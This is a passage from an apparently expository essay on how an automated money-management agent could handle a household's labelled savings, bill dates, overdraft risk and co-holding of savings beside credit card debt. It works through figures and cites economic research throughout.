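The agent could also keep the labels in software while holding the money wherever it earns the most. In *Twenty Years After The Social Meaning of Money*, a collection of essays by Bandelj, Fourcade and colleagues (2016), Zelizer expects electronic payments to make it easier for people to separate their money. The petrol budgets suggest that a label can work without an account or an envelope behind it. It is unknown whether a label survives when an agent maintains it and the household never handles the money.

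### Telling a working rule from a forgotten label

Many people divide their money on purpose. *How Consumers Budget* (Zhang, Sussman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey in which about 66% of respondents said they currently budget, and budgeting was widespread at every income level. An agent therefore shouldn't start by assuming that a label is left over from an earlier plan. But a household can remember and follow a rule that doesn't help it, for example by moving $150 a month into its car account and borrowing an extra $150 on its card to do so.

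These checks would help separate the cases:

| What the agent looks at | Rule that restrains spending | Rule offset by borrowing | Forgotten label |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the household raises its monthly transfer by $50 | Other spending falls | Card debt grows faster | No deliberate increases |
| After a withdrawal | The household pays it back from income | The household pays it back while borrowing more | No repayment |
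| After a message showing the balance and its name | The money stays, or the household confirms the purpose | The same | The household moves or renames it |

The message is the easiest of these, and the only one that doesn't require waiting for the household to act. It should be neutral, because a suggestion to repay the card would test persuasion rather than memory. The agent also needs to know that someone read the message.

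If a large payment to a car dealer left the account two years ago and only the leftover money remains, the purpose on the label has probably been met. The label's age alone is weaker evidence of that, though an old label may restrain spending less than a new one. Choe and Kan find that people who set a budget for a single purchase far in advance can end up spending more than those who set it later.

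Comparing spending before and after a larger transfer is the only check that measures restraint directly, but it is almost useless for a single household. If monthly spending has a standard deviation of about $400 for ordinary reasons, a year of records on each side of the transfer gives the estimated change a standard error of $163, which is too large to detect an effect of $50. Reducing the error to $25 would take 512 months, or 43 years, of records on each side. An agent can learn from the household's own records whether a label is remembered, but it needs evidence from many households to learn whether such labels restrain spending.

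### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could get that evidence by recruiting households that have both a labelled savings account and a card balance accruing interest, and that agree to let an agent manage both. They would randomly assign the households to three groups. The agent would leave the first group's money alone and use the second group's labelled savings to repay their cards. For the third group, it would also repay the cards from the labelled savings, but then refill the savings account each month under its old name.

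Every household should also get a guarantee that it can borrow the repaid sum back at 4% for the labelled purpose or an emergency. Without it, households that did badly after repayment might have done so for lack of cash rather than restraint, and the experiment couldn't separate the two causes.

The main outcome should be savings minus debts after one year and after two, since interest saved would look good even if the household had spent it all. If labels don't affect spending, the households whose cards the agent repaid should be ahead by the full interest gain, $756 after a year for a household like ours. If labels restrain spending, the gap should be smaller or negative, and refilling the account should restore some of the gain. If the one-year change in net savings has a standard deviation of $5,000 across households, researchers would need about 690 households in each group for an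 80% chance of detecting a $756 difference, and about 2,750 in each to detect half that.

Before assigning participants to groups, the researchers should ask them what the account is for and keep the answers from the agent. They could then measure how often the agent's checks wrongly classify a current plan as forgotten. They should also count the households that refuse to take part, because the people who guard a fund most closely are the least likely to let software empty it, and results from those who agree wouldn't apply to them.

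Net savings would still miss what Zelizer describes, and would count all extra spending as a loss, even if the household was glad to have spent the money. So at the end of the second year, the researchers should let each household choose whether to have the agent manage its labelled money the same way again. If a household finished $700 ahead and still declines, that is fairly clear evidence of how much it valued the label.

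## How bill dates decide how much of a balance is free

An agent that leaves the car account alone still has to decide how much of the $2,900 in checking the household can spare. The checking account has no label, but the household may need most of the money in it for bills due before the next payday.

### Calculating free cash

To calculate free cash, the agent projects the balance forward day by day and finds the lowest point before income restores it. It then subtracts a margin for errors in the forecast:

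$$F = \max\left\{0,\ \min_{0\le t\le T}\left[B - \sum_{s=1}^{t}\left(b_s + x_s - y_s\right)\right] - m\right\}$$

*B* is today's available balance, *T* is the day the main pay arrives, and *m* is the margin. On each day *s*, *b* is the bills that leave the account, *x* is everyday spending, and *y* is any smaller income that arrives before the main pay. The agent counts the payments on day *T* but leaves out the main pay, because it can't be sure which the bank will process first. If the result is negative, free cash is zero.

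Suppose the household spends $45 a day and has four bills due before its pay arrives on day 10. This table shows the balance at the end of each day, with the day-10 figures taken just before the pay arrives:

| Day | Bill | No transfer | $1,000 moved today | $690 moved today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | None | $2,900 | $1,900 | $2,210 |
| 3 | Card payment, $130 | $2,635 | $1,635 | $1,945 |
| 5 | Utilities, $180 | $2,365 | $1,365 | $1,675 |
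| 7 | Rent, $1,450 | $825 | −$175 | $135 |
| 8 | Six-monthly insurance, $640 | $140 | −$860 | −$550 |
| 10 | None | $50 | −$950 | −$640 |

With no margin, free cash is $50. If the agent moves $1,000 into savings, the transfer earns about $1.10 by payday, but the rent overdraws the account by $175. If the bank pays the rent anyway, the insurance overdraws the account further the next day. If the bank refuses the rent payment, the insurance clears, but the household still owes its landlord $1,450.

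An agent that sees only 90 days of transactions misses the insurance premium, which the household last paid about 175 days ago, so it estimates free cash at $690. If it moves that much, the rent clears with $135 to spare, and then the premium overdraws the account by $550. Six months of records would include the last premium, but the agent could mistake it for a one-time purchase. It would need almost a year of records to see two premiums.

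The formula uses the lowest balance because the account can run short and recover before payday. If a partner's $600 paycheck arrived on day 9, the household would reach day 10 with $650. But moving $650 today would still overdraw the account, because the balance falls to $140 on day 8 even without the transfer.

### How large the margin should be

With a margin of zero, the agent assumes that the household spends exactly $45 every day. Suppose instead that daily spending has a standard deviation of $40 and that one day's spending doesn't affect the next. Over ten days, the standard deviation of total spending is $40 × √10, or about $126. A household willing to run short in one pay period out of 20 needs a margin of about $208. If it will accept only one in 100, it needs about $294.

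Both margins are larger than the $50 the household has left, so it has no free cash. Even if the agent does nothing, the household has about a 35% chance of running out of money before payday. To meet the one-in-twenty standard, the agent would have to move about $160 into checking, and the obvious source is the car account.

Spending also varies over the month. Vellekoop's *Explaining Intra-Monthly Consumption Patterns* finds that spending on food and other non-durable goods rises by 30% to 48% on the day people pay their rent or mortgage. Households that paid for housing on the same date had very similar spending patterns whether their income came weekly, fortnightly or monthly. If our household spent 40% more than usual on day 7, that would use up $18 of its $50.

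A margin based on ordinary spending doesn't protect against a bill the agent has left out. With a margin of $208, the agent that missed the insurance would estimate free cash at $482, and moving that much would still leave the account $342 overdrawn on day 8. The margin also wouldn't cover a new boiler, the kind of expense a buffer is meant for.

### When payments leave and pay arrives

When someone pays with a debit card, the bank usually sets the money aside at once and finishes processing the payment later. Until then, the payment is pending and lowers the available balance but not the posted balance. An agent should start from the available balance, after checking that it doesn't include an overdraft limit. That balance still leaves out uncashed cheques and direct debits that companies haven't yet sent to the bank.

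A customer can have enough money when they make a purchase and still pay an overdraft fee when the payment settles. According to the National Consumer Law Center (2025), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, ordered the credit union Navy Federal to pay $95 million over such surprise fees.

Pay can also appear in an account some days after payday. Gelman, Kariv and colleagues (2015), in *How Individuals Respond to a Liquidity Shock*, studied records from an app that logs in to users' accounts each day. Balances peaked two days after payday, partly because banks took time to make deposits available and partly because the app often picked up a deposit a day late. An agent that uses a similar data connection may see the same delay. If our household couldn't use its pay until day 12, two more days of spending would take its balance from $50 in credit to $40 overdrawn.

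Weekends add another delay. *When Is It Hard to Make Ends Meet?* (Baugh, Leary and Wang, 2017) reports that overdrafts and bounced cheques in bank records fell from Friday to Sunday and jumped on Monday. The paper attributes this partly to how banks process weekend transactions. An agent that checks the balance on a Sunday could miss payments the household has already made.

### What running short costs

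If a payment is larger than the balance, the bank can cover it and charge an overdraft fee, or return it unpaid. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes overdraft fees from fees for bounced cheques, although banks report the two together. A returned rent payment can cost more than a covered one, because the bank may charge for returning it, the landlord may add a returned-payment fee, and the rent is still due.

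Some banks have abolished overdraft fees, but others still charge $25 to $35 per overdraft, according to Consumers' Checkbook's *Overdraft Fees Remain Costly*. If the fee is $35, moving $1,000 into savings for ten days loses money on average if it raises the chance of a single fee by more than about three percentage points. Using the $1,000 to pay down the card would save about $6 in interest over the same ten days, so it would lose money on average only if it raised that chance by more than about 17 points.

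US banks collected $1.6 billion in overdraft fees in the third quarter of 2026, up 9.4% from the previous quarter and the most in four years, according to *US bank overdraft fees jump 9% to four-year high, data shows* (Gandel and Gillison, 2026). The National Consumer Law Center's *Overdraft Fees Rising In Absence of CFPB Rule* (2026) gives a much larger estimate of $12.1 billion for all of 2024, but this includes credit unions. Small banks may explain some of the remaining gap, since only banks with more than $1 billion in assets have to itemise these fees.

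Overdraft fees vary widely between banks. In 2025, Woodforest Bank collected $94 per account and Arvest Bank collected $45. These averages include accounts that were never overdrawn, so the average for customers who overdraw is higher. Most of these customers have low incomes and low credit scores, and many pay several fees. An agent that overestimates free cash is therefore most likely to harm the customers least able to afford the fees.

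### When bills and pay fall on different dates

A household that planned perfectly would get through a long wait for its pay as easily as a short one, if it knew the dates in advance. Social Security, the US public pension and disability programme, is a good test of this. It pays many recipients on the second, third or fourth Wednesday of the month, depending on their birthday, so they wait 28 days for the next payment in a month with four Wednesdays and 35 days in a month with five.

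Baugh and colleagues followed 33,825 of these households between 2010 and 2015. On any given day, a household was 5% more likely to overdraw during a 35-day wait than during a 28-day one, and 16% more likely to take out an online payday loan. In separate records from payday lenders' shops, the increase in borrowing was 31%. The effect on overdrafts is small in absolute terms, raising the daily chance from about 0.7% to 0.74%, but it appeared even though households could have looked up every payment date months earlier.

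They also did little to arrange their bills around their income. People paid on the second Wednesday received their money two weeks before those paid on the fourth, yet the two groups' due dates differed by only about a day. Those paid on the fourth Wednesday, shortly before many bills fell due, ran short less often. An extra week between income and bills was associated with a 34% rise in bounced cheques. The estimates for overdrafts (10%) and online payday loans (47%) were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

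The researchers had to infer due dates from the day of the month each household usually paid, and they counted only card, mortgage and car payments that recurred roughly every month. An agent that reads bank records the same way would learn when a household tends to pay, which may be well before or after the bill is due. It would also miss our household's insurance, no matter how many years of records it had.

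Dahan and Nisan's *Late Payments, Liquidity Constraints and the Mismatch between Due Dates and Paydays* uses actual due dates from Jerusalem's water company. The company sets them according to when its staff read the meters, so the same household's bill may fall due before its benefit payment one time and after it the next. Working-age people on income support were 10.3 percentage points more likely to pay late when the bill was due the day before their benefit arrived. The average water bill in the city was only about $110. An agent that moved that amount out of a similar household's checking account just before payday could also make a late payment more likely.

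Baugh and Correia (2022), in *Does paycheck frequency matter?*, found that more frequent pay led households to borrow less on their cards and spend less, but also to have more instances of financial distress. Frequent pay also makes free cash harder to calculate. If our household received the same income weekly, each pay cheque would be about $970, which doesn't cover the rent. The agent would have to look beyond the next payday and keep part of one week's pay for the following week.

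In two months of the year, people on fortnightly pay receive three pay cheques instead of two. Zhang, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, finds that they spend more after those months, and that a lack of cash probably doesn't explain it. A household may rely on the third cheque to pay its insurance, but an agent might treat it as spare because it isn't needed for the usual monthly bills.

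Households that are close to running out of money often manage by watching what they spend. *Limited and varying consumer attention* finds that people who had just answered survey questions about overdrafts were less likely to incur a fee that month. They did this by making fewer debit payments and cancelling automatic withdrawals, not by keeping higher balances. So if an agent moves money without telling the household, someone may keep spending based on the old balance.

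### Late payment as a short loan

Some people pay bills late because it is the cheapest way to borrow, so a history of late payments is not always a problem an agent should fix. The clearest evidence comes from the US government shutdown of 1 to 16 October 2013. Affected federal workers received one pay cheque about 40% smaller than usual and got the missing money within two weeks. By the time the smaller cheque arrived, they had good reason to expect the repayment.

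Before the shutdown, the median worker in Gelman and colleagues' data had enough in checking and savings to cover eight days of average spending. Among the third of workers with the least, the average balance on the day before payday was zero.

Workers covered most of the lost pay by spending less and drawing on their balances. They covered another 16% by postponing payments, including mortgage and card bills. Many who would normally have paid their mortgage early in October paid it later that month. On average, workers didn't spend more on their cards. Some card balances stayed higher for a month or two because of delayed payments, but the researchers found no meaningful increase in late fees or interest.

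Paying a mortgage later in the month usually incurs no fee. Many lenders allow a grace period and then charge 4% to 6% of the overdue payment, or $58 to $87 on a payment of $1,450. They can't report the payment as late to credit agencies until it is at least 30 days overdue.

The shutdown was an unusually easy case because it was widely known why these workers were short of money, and some companies advertised payment options or waived late fees. Steven Tadelis, who worked on the study, told the Washington Examiner that the situation would be different if pay were more than a couple of weeks late or never made up.

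Our household could borrow in the same way. Suppose it has to spend an extra $200 this week, which would leave it $150 short by day 10. If it pays its $180 utility bill on day 11 instead of day 5, it stays $30 above zero. With a $5 late fee, it has borrowed $180 for six days at an annual rate of about 170%. The rate is high, but a $35 overdraft fee would cost seven times as much as the late fee. An agent that paid every bill as soon as it arrived would remove this option.

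Whether it is cheaper to pay a bill late or overdraw the account depends on local charges. In Jerusalem, the first warning letter about a water bill adds about $5, while an overdraft the size of the bill would cost much less. Dahan and Nisan describe paying late as a "forced loan", since people with little access to credit may have no better option.

Households can lose out when a company stops letting them delay bill payments. *Microcredit From Delaying Bill Payments* uses records from a large water company in Manila to estimate the effect of making customers pay in advance through prepaid meters. The company would recover less revenue than it would need to compensate households for their losses.

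### When reminders backfire

Some people pay late because they forget, and reminders can help them. Medina (2021), in *Side Effects of Nudging*, tested reminders about upcoming card payments on a financial management platform in Brazil. The reminders reduced late fees by 14% but raised overdraft fees on checking accounts by 9%.

Total fees rose by 5% for people who had used overdrafts before and fell by 15% for everyone else. *Selective Attention in Consumer Finance* (Medina, 2018), which presents an earlier version of the results, reports that 31% of users who avoided a late card payment incurred overdraft fees instead.

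The trial randomly assigned 26,069 users, all of whom had recently paid a late fee, to four groups:

- 5,987 received messages early in the billing cycle that encouraged them to set money aside, followed by alerts near the due date.
- 4,038 received only the alerts.
- 5,954 received other messages, to test whether any contact from the platform would have had the same effect.
- 10,090 received no messages.

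The messages ran for two billing cycles in late 2015. Medina's explanation is that a reminder can make the card payment seem more important than it is, so people pay it without considering what else the money has to cover.

An agent told only to prevent late fees could do more damage than the reminders did. Someone who gets a reminder can still check their balance and decide to wait, whereas the agent would make the payment. But an agent that can see both accounts could also do better than a reminder by comparing the late fee with the likely overdraft fee before it pays.

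The agent could also check why earlier payments were late. Before assigning users to groups, Medina recorded whether each user had enough money in checking when the platform's data showed a late fee. A household that had the money probably forgot to pay, so automatic payment would help. A household that didn't may have been waiting for payday, and paying sooner could push it into an overdraft.

### What the agent can see and what it has to ask

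Bank records contain much of the calendar an agent needs, but they leave some important gaps:

| Subject | What the agent can see | What it must ask |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Past dates and amounts | Whether the next pay cheque will be smaller or late |
| Monthly bills | When the household usually pays | The actual due dates and grace periods |
| Less frequent bills | Payments within the history it holds | Which bills are missing |
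| Payments already made | Pending card payments and transfers scheduled at the bank | Cheques that nobody has cashed |
| Late payments | The dates and any bank fees | Whether the household paid late on purpose |

If the agent can also read the household's email, it may find the insurance renewal notice and the utility company's terms. It probably won't find a promise to pay a neighbour in cash on Friday, or learn that someone is about to take a week of unpaid leave.

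If the agent asks a general question such as "Do you have any other bills?", the household has to remember them. The agent would do better to list the four or five payments it expects, with their dates, and ask what is missing. Someone who sees rent and utilities on the list but no insurance is more likely to notice the gap.

A single transfer of $690 would earn 76 cents by payday, which isn't worth the time the household would spend explaining its insurance. Asking about it is worthwhile if the agent will manage the account all year, because the household has to explain only once.

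An agent that knows the actual due dates could also ask companies to change them. If the card company and the utility agreed to collect just after payday, the household's lowest balance before its pay arrived would rise from $50 to $360. The household would still have to pay those bills from its next pay cheque, but that cheque doesn't have to cover the rent.

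## Whether savings held beside expensive debt are idle

The free-cash calculation protects the household only until its next payday. If the boiler breaks or someone loses a job, the $5,000 in the "car" account may be the household's only buffer. If the household tells the agent that it no longer plans to buy a car, the agent could use that money to clear the $4,200 card balance and save $756 a year in interest, but that would leave the household with $800 in savings.

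Many American households are in a similar position, and economists have argued for more than twenty years about whether they are making a mistake.

### The credit card debt puzzle

Gross and Souleles (2001), in *Do Liquidity Constraints and Interest Rates Matter for Consumer Behavior?*, studied how American cardholders respond to changes in their credit limits and interest rates. They also found that many people borrowed on their cards while holding savings that paid very little interest, a pattern that standard models couldn't easily explain. More than 90% of people with card debt had some money in checking or savings accounts, according to *Elastic Plastic*, Knowledge at Wharton's summary of the research.

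Anyone who has just been paid needs some money in the bank for the rent. But a third of the sample held more than a month's income, which is hard to explain by the timing of pay and bills. Economists call holding both savings and expensive debt "co-holding", and they call the question of why people do it the credit card debt puzzle.

*Household Need for Liquidity and the Credit Card Debt Puzzle* (Telyukova, 2012) classed 27% of working-age American households as co-holders in 2001, meaning that they had more than $500 in the bank, owed more than $500 on their cards, and paid off their balances only sometimes or never. The median co-holder owed $3,800 and had $3,000 in the bank, so putting its savings toward the card would have emptied its account. Co-holders lost an average of $734 a year, or 1.5% of their after-tax income. Our household's $756 is also 1.5% of its pay.

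People who hold savings while carrying credit card debt tend to have middling incomes and at least average education and financial literacy, according to *Precautionary borrowing and the credit card debt puzzle* (Druedahl and Jørgensen, 2018). It is therefore unlikely that most of them don't understand interest rates.

### Bills that a card can't pay

Telyukova argues that households keep savings beside card debt because some expenses require cash. Some of these expenses are predictable, such as rent and mortgage payments, while others are not, such as a repair by a small contractor who doesn't take cards. In her model, a household decides how much card debt to repay before it knows how much cash it will need. If it repays too much, it may be unable to pay for an emergency.

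The model accounts for 44% to 56% of co-holding households, depending on how it represents income risk, and for all the cash that the median co-holder keeps. In the model, about half of the money households hold is a precaution against unexpected expenses, and the rest pays for ordinary ones. With a different assumption about borrowing limits, the model can explain all co-holding households, which suggests that its results depend heavily on details that are hard to measure.

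Druedahl and Jørgensen reasonably object that far more businesses accept cards than thirty years ago, so if a need for cash caused most co-holding, the share of households doing it should have fallen sharply. That share fluctuated between 20% and 30% from 1989 to 2013, with at most a slight decline after 1998.

An agent can partly check this explanation for one household. Our household pays its $1,450 rent from checking. If its landlord doesn't take cards, the household can't use its $4,200 of unused credit to pay the rent after a job loss.

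### Credit that can disappear

Unused credit is also less reliable than cash. In *How Important Is Variability in Consumer Credit Limits?*, Fulford (2014) examined a large sample of American credit reports from 1999 to 2013 and found that 2.7% of people lost all access to card borrowing in any given quarter. If the risk is the same every quarter, that is about 10% a year. Many more people had their limits reduced. After the 2008 financial crisis, limits fell by one-fourth overall, and even people with excellent credit scores lost accounts.

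Some of these closures were the customer's choice. In a survey that Fulford also used, 14.9% of people said they had closed a card account in the past year, and 5.4% said their bank had closed one.

A card company can stop a customer from borrowing more at any time, but it can't demand immediate repayment of what the customer already owes. Druedahl and Jørgensen build this asymmetry into their model's borrowing limit, which in their main version is

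$$D_t \le \max\{(1-\lambda)\,D_{t-1},\ a_t\,\varphi P_t\}$$

Here *D* is card debt, λ is the share of it that the household must repay each quarter, and φ*P* is a credit limit proportional to normal income. *a* is 1 if the card company allows new borrowing and 0 if it has cut it off. When *a* is 0, the household can keep its old debt, less the required repayments.

As long as the card works, our household can borrow back whatever it repays. If the company closes the card, the household has $5,000 to spend, or $800 if it had used its savings to repay the debt. By keeping the savings, it in effect pays $756 a year to insure $4,200 of spending power against losing the card.

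Fulford's model explains all of the puzzle. Druedahl and Jørgensen's model is more realistic in several ways, including its required monthly payments, and explains about half. In their simulation, 13% of households choose to hold savings and expensive debt at the same time, compared with 25% in the survey data.

The result depends on how likely people are to lose their cards when they need them most. In the model, the risk is four times as high for the unemployed. Without that link, the share of co-holders falls from 13% to 9%. If the overall risk is 0.5% a quarter instead of 2.6%, the share falls to 3%. There is some evidence for the link. Among Americans who were carrying a card balance in 2007, 22% of those who later became unemployed had no card by 2009, compared with 9% of those who didn't. But these figures come from a severe recession, and they don't show whether lenders or cardholders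 closed the accounts.

In the model, people's beliefs about the risk are enough to produce co-holding, even if those beliefs are wrong. Our household might be keeping $5,000 because it greatly overestimates the chance of losing access to its card. It also pays more for this insurance than the households in the model, because the gap between its card rate and its savings rate is 18 percentage points, compared with about 12 for theirs.

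### Self-control, habit and error

Another explanation is that people leave some of their card debt unpaid to limit how much more they can spend on the card. Bertaut, Haliassos and Reiter describe a patient "accountant" who does this to restrain an impatient "shopper". The two could be parts of one person, like Shefrin and Thaler's planner and doer, or partners in a marriage.

Telyukova points out that a household could get the same restraint for free by lowering its credit limit or holding fewer cards. Many people also have a debit card, so the shopper can spend the savings anyway. Co-holders seem more impulsive than other people, at least in British data, but none of these studies estimates how much of the puzzle self-control explains.

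Some couples appear to co-hold savings and expensive debt because one partner owns the savings and the other owes the debt. Using records from a large Finnish bank, Vihriälä (2022) found in *Intra-household Frictions, Anchoring, and the Credit Card Debt Puzzle* that couples co-hold 42% more, relative to income, when their accounts are combined than when each partner is counted separately. An agent with access to both partners' accounts may think that using the savings to pay off the debt is an obvious way to save money, while the partners see it as one person paying the other's bills.

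The Finnish records also provide the best evidence that some co-holding is a mistake. About 40% of the card bill payments that customers made manually were at or near the minimum, and people who regularly paid so little accounted for 59% of co-holding by individuals. Many had plenty in the bank and little reason to fear losing credit. Vihriälä suggests that they treated the minimum on the bill as a guide to how much to pay. This habit could explain at most 59% of co-holding by individuals, because some of these people may have had other reasons for paying the minimum.

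Co-holding can also be brief. In *The Coholding Puzzle*, Gathergood and Olafsson studied daily records from Iceland, where people usually borrow through overdrafts at about 12% and their deposits earn almost nothing. People held both savings and an overdraft on 15% of days, but the median spell lasted only ten days and most of the sums were modest. Spells were more likely to begin when people spent on things such as gambling, alcohol and fuel, which they tended to charge to the overdrawn account. They didn't tend to follow unemployment, a fall in income or illness. Co-holding with card debt lasted much longer in Finland, where two-thirds of the households with substantial co-holding were still doing it a year later.

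| Explanation | How much of the puzzle it accounts for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Some bills need cash | 44–56% of US co-holders in Telyukova's model | The spread of cards should have reduced co-holding |
| Credit can disappear | All of it in Fulford's model, about half in Druedahl and Jørgensen's | The answer depends on how large people think the risk is |
| Self-control | No estimate | People have cheaper ways to limit their spending |
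| Paying near the minimum | At most 59% of individual co-holding in Finland | Low payments can have other causes |

These shares can't be added together because each model tests one main explanation, and a household could have several reasons at once. The models also show only that sensible households could behave this way, not that they do. Still, an agent that finds savings beside card debt should give substantial weight to the possibility that the household needs the cash.

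### How often shocks come and what they cost

In the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026), 59% of adults reported at least one major unexpected expense in the previous year. The most common was a major vehicle repair or replacement (30%), followed by a house or appliance repair (22%) and medical costs (21%). The median cost of each was between $1,000 and $1,999.

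An older series of surveys by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gives somewhat higher numbers. *Financial Shocks, Emergency Savings, and Building Financial Resilience* (Fulford, Fox and Camaione-Lind, 2026) reports that 68% of households had an unexpected expense within a year, and that the median total for those households was $4,500. The median vehicle expense was $2,000, but a quarter of vehicle expenses were $5,000 or more. In both surveys, people decided for themselves what was major or unexpected. Someone who drives a fifteen-year-old car can expect a large repair eventually but can't predict when.

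Drops in income are less common than unexpected bills, but they are often larger. In the same data, 30% of households had a significant drop in income, with a median loss of $7,000, which is more than our household's entire savings. Across all households, including those with no shock, unexpected expenses took about 10% of income and income drops about 6%. *Expense shocks matter* (Fulford and Low, 2026) finds that unexpected expenses, more than strategic choices, drive many loan defaults and costly sales of assets. Economists who study only income risk will therefore underestimate how much cash people need.

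The right buffer also depends on a person's stage of life. Financial planners often suggest saving three to six months of income, a rule that reflects the risk of losing a job, according to the Center for Retirement Research (2025). Retired people have less reason to worry about job loss and more to worry about health and family costs.

A 2019 JPMorgan Chase Institute study of bank records suggests a smaller target. It estimated that families need about six weeks of take-home pay in cash to get through a drop in income and a jump in spending at the same time, and that 65% of families had less. For our household, six weeks' pay is about $5,800. The household falls short of that even if it leaves the car fund alone, because most of the money in checking is for bills.

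Repaying the whole card would leave our household less prepared for an emergency than most people. In the Federal Reserve's *Savings and Investments*, a chapter of its household survey, 38% of adults said they could cover an emergency of $5,000 or more from savings alone, while 30% couldn't cover $500. Our household would fall from the first group to just above the second, with $800 left.

About 70% of the survey's respondents said they could pay at least $500 from savings, but only 63% said they would pay a $400 bill with cash or with a card they would clear at the next statement. The gap is small, but it is consistent with some people choosing to borrow and keep their savings for the next emergency.

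### Households with wealth but little cash

A household can be fairly rich and still be unable to pay for a car repair. *The Wealthy Hand-to-Mouth* (2014), by Greg Kaplan, Giovanni Violante and Justin Weidner, estimates that about a third of American households had very little cash relative to their pay, and that roughly two-thirds of those owned substantial assets, such as a home or a retirement account, that they couldn't quickly turn into cash.

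This can be reasonable, because a home provides somewhere to live and a retirement account usually earns more than a savings account. A household may accept an occasional tight month in return for a better standard of living later. But it makes net worth a poor measure of how safely an agent can move the household's cash. Telyukova's median co-holder had a net worth of about $85,000 and only $3,000 in the bank.

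Selling a home takes months, and banks are reluctant to lend against a home when the owner has just lost their job. Retirement money is easier to reach but can be expensive. Someone in the 22% tax bracket who withdraws early from a traditional retirement account and owes the usual 10% penalty would need to take out about $2,650 to pay an $1,800 repair bill. In the Federal Reserve's survey, 5% of non-retired people who had a major unexpected expense cashed out retirement savings within the year, compared with 2% of those who had no such expense.

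An agent that measures its success by net worth could make this problem worse. It might move a household's spare cash into a retirement account and correctly report that the household will be richer at 65, but leave the household unable to fix the car it needs for work.

### When a better balance sheet didn't help

In *Liquidity versus Wealth in Household Debt Obligations* (2020), Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel studied struggling American borrowers who owed more on their mortgages than their homes were worth after the 2008 crisis. Some had their monthly payments lowered. Others got the same payment reduction and also had an average of about $70,000 taken off what they owed. The extra debt relief greatly increased their net worth but had no significant effect on how often they defaulted or how much they spent.

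Ganong and Noel also looked at borrowers whose lenders gave them longer to repay. The extra time lowered their monthly payments, left their long-term obligations about the same, and significantly reduced defaults. Many borrowers who received debt relief still owed more than their homes were worth, so they couldn't borrow against the improvement. The result might be different for people who could.

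An agent that considered only total interest would tend to reject a longer loan, even for a household about to miss a payment. Repaying a card uses up cash now but also removes a monthly payment. Our household would no longer owe $130 a month on its card, but it would take about 32 months to recover the $4,200 it had spent.

*The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers to Pay Down Credit Card Debt* (Benedict Guttman-Kenney, Paul Adams and colleagues, 2023) describes a British experiment meant to get people to repay their credit cards faster. Many cardholders set up an automatic payment for only the minimum. The researchers made that option less prominent for some of about 40,000 new cardholders. Far more people then chose a fixed monthly amount, which looked like a success.

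Seven months after people were steered away from the minimum payment, their debts were no lower. Some had set up no automatic payment and missed more payments, others had picked fixed amounts barely above the minimum, and people made fewer extra payments by hand. This weakens the case for blaming co-holding mainly on the minimum payment. An agent should judge a change to someone's payments by their total debt and cash some months later, because the person may offset the change elsewhere.

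Automatic pension saving raises a similar question, since people might borrow to replace the money that goes into their pensions. The evidence is mixed. When the US Army began automatically enrolling new civilian employees in a retirement plan, their contributions after four years were higher by about 4% of annual salary. John Beshears, James Choi and colleagues (2022) found no significant change in the employees' credit scores or in their debts other than car loans and first mortgages, in *Borrowing to Save?*.

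A later British study by Beshears and others compared employees at small employers that introduced workplace pensions at different times. Each extra month of enrolment added £32 to £38 to the average employee's pension savings and about £7 to unsecured debts such as personal loans and overdrafts, so borrowing offset roughly a fifth of the new saving. Loan defaults fell slightly. One possible reason for the difference is that the Army's employees had steadier jobs, but the studies don't test this.

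The two studies show that an agent can't assume people will pay for a larger pension entirely by spending less. Most people in both studies still ended up with more savings than new debt, so the results don't show that automatic saving is harmful.

### How much of the card to repay

Suppose the car breaks down after the household has repaid the whole card. The repair costs $1,800, the household has $800, and it can't use credit. Someone loses three weeks' pay because they can't get to work, which comes to about $3,000 with a late fee or two. Repaying the card loses money on average only if the yearly chance of such an event is above

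$$\frac{756}{3000} \approx 25\%$$

This assumes the household still benefits from a full year of lower interest. If it got none of that benefit in a year when the car broke down, as in the earlier car fund calculation, the threshold would be about 20%.

The event requires both an expense and a lack of usable credit. The yearly chance of a major unexpected expense is about 59%, so the household would have to lack usable credit in 43% of those cases to reach the threshold. Card closures alone would cause this far less often. At Fulford's rate of 2.7% a quarter, a card that works today has about a 5% chance of being closed at a randomly chosen time in the next year. The chance of having a major unexpected expense while the card is closed would then be about 3%, and full repayment would be better unless the harm exceeded about $24,000.

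The answer changes if many expenses need cash. If the household could pay a third of its unexpected expenses only in cash, the yearly chance would rise to about 22%, close to the threshold. This figure probably overstates the danger, because not every unexpected expense is larger than $800 or as harmful as three weeks without pay. But closures and job losses tend to come together, so the risk is higher than multiplying their separate probabilities would give.

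The household could also repay only part of the card. Repaying $2,400 gains $432 a year and leaves $2,600 in savings, enough to cover the $1,800 repair with $800 left. Compared with full repayment, the household gives up $324 a year to keep another $1,800 in cash. Keeping that cash is worth it if it has more than about an 11% chance each year of preventing a $3,000 loss.

For example, suppose there is a 12% chance of an emergency that $2,600 would cover but $800 wouldn't, and a 4% chance of one that would take most of the $5,000. Credit isn't available in either case, and being short costs $3,000:

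| Repaid | Savings left | Interest gained | Average loss from being short | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $2,400 | $2,600 | $432 | $120 | $312 |
| $4,200 | $800 | $756 | $480 | $276 |

Partial repayment is the best of the three on these assumptions, but only by $36. If the 12% were 10%, full repayment would be best. Leaving the savings alone is clearly the worst choice here, though it would be the best for a household with a much greater risk of large cash expenses. A household that particularly fears a disaster might also accept a lower average result to avoid one.

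These figures ignore the $200 a month the household has been paying toward the card. After full repayment, putting that money into savings would restore the $1,800 in five months. After partial repayment, it would clear the remaining debt in about ten months, so keeping the extra cash would cost about $150 instead of $324. Full repayment would therefore save less, but it would also leave the household exposed for less time. These effects roughly cancel out, and the two plans break even at a yearly chance of about 12%.

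The same reasoning works for any buffer. Let *b* be the savings the household keeps, *N* the cash it will need for emergencies in a year that it can't put on credit, and *h* the harm from each dollar it is short. While it still has card debt, the yearly cost of its choice is

$$(R-r)\,b + h\,E[\max(N-b,\,0)]$$

The first part is the interest it gives up, and the second is the average harm from running short. Adding a dollar to the buffer costs *R* − *r* and prevents *h* dollars of harm whenever *N* is larger than *b*. The household should therefore keep adding to the buffer until

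$$P(N>b)=\frac{R-r}{h}$$

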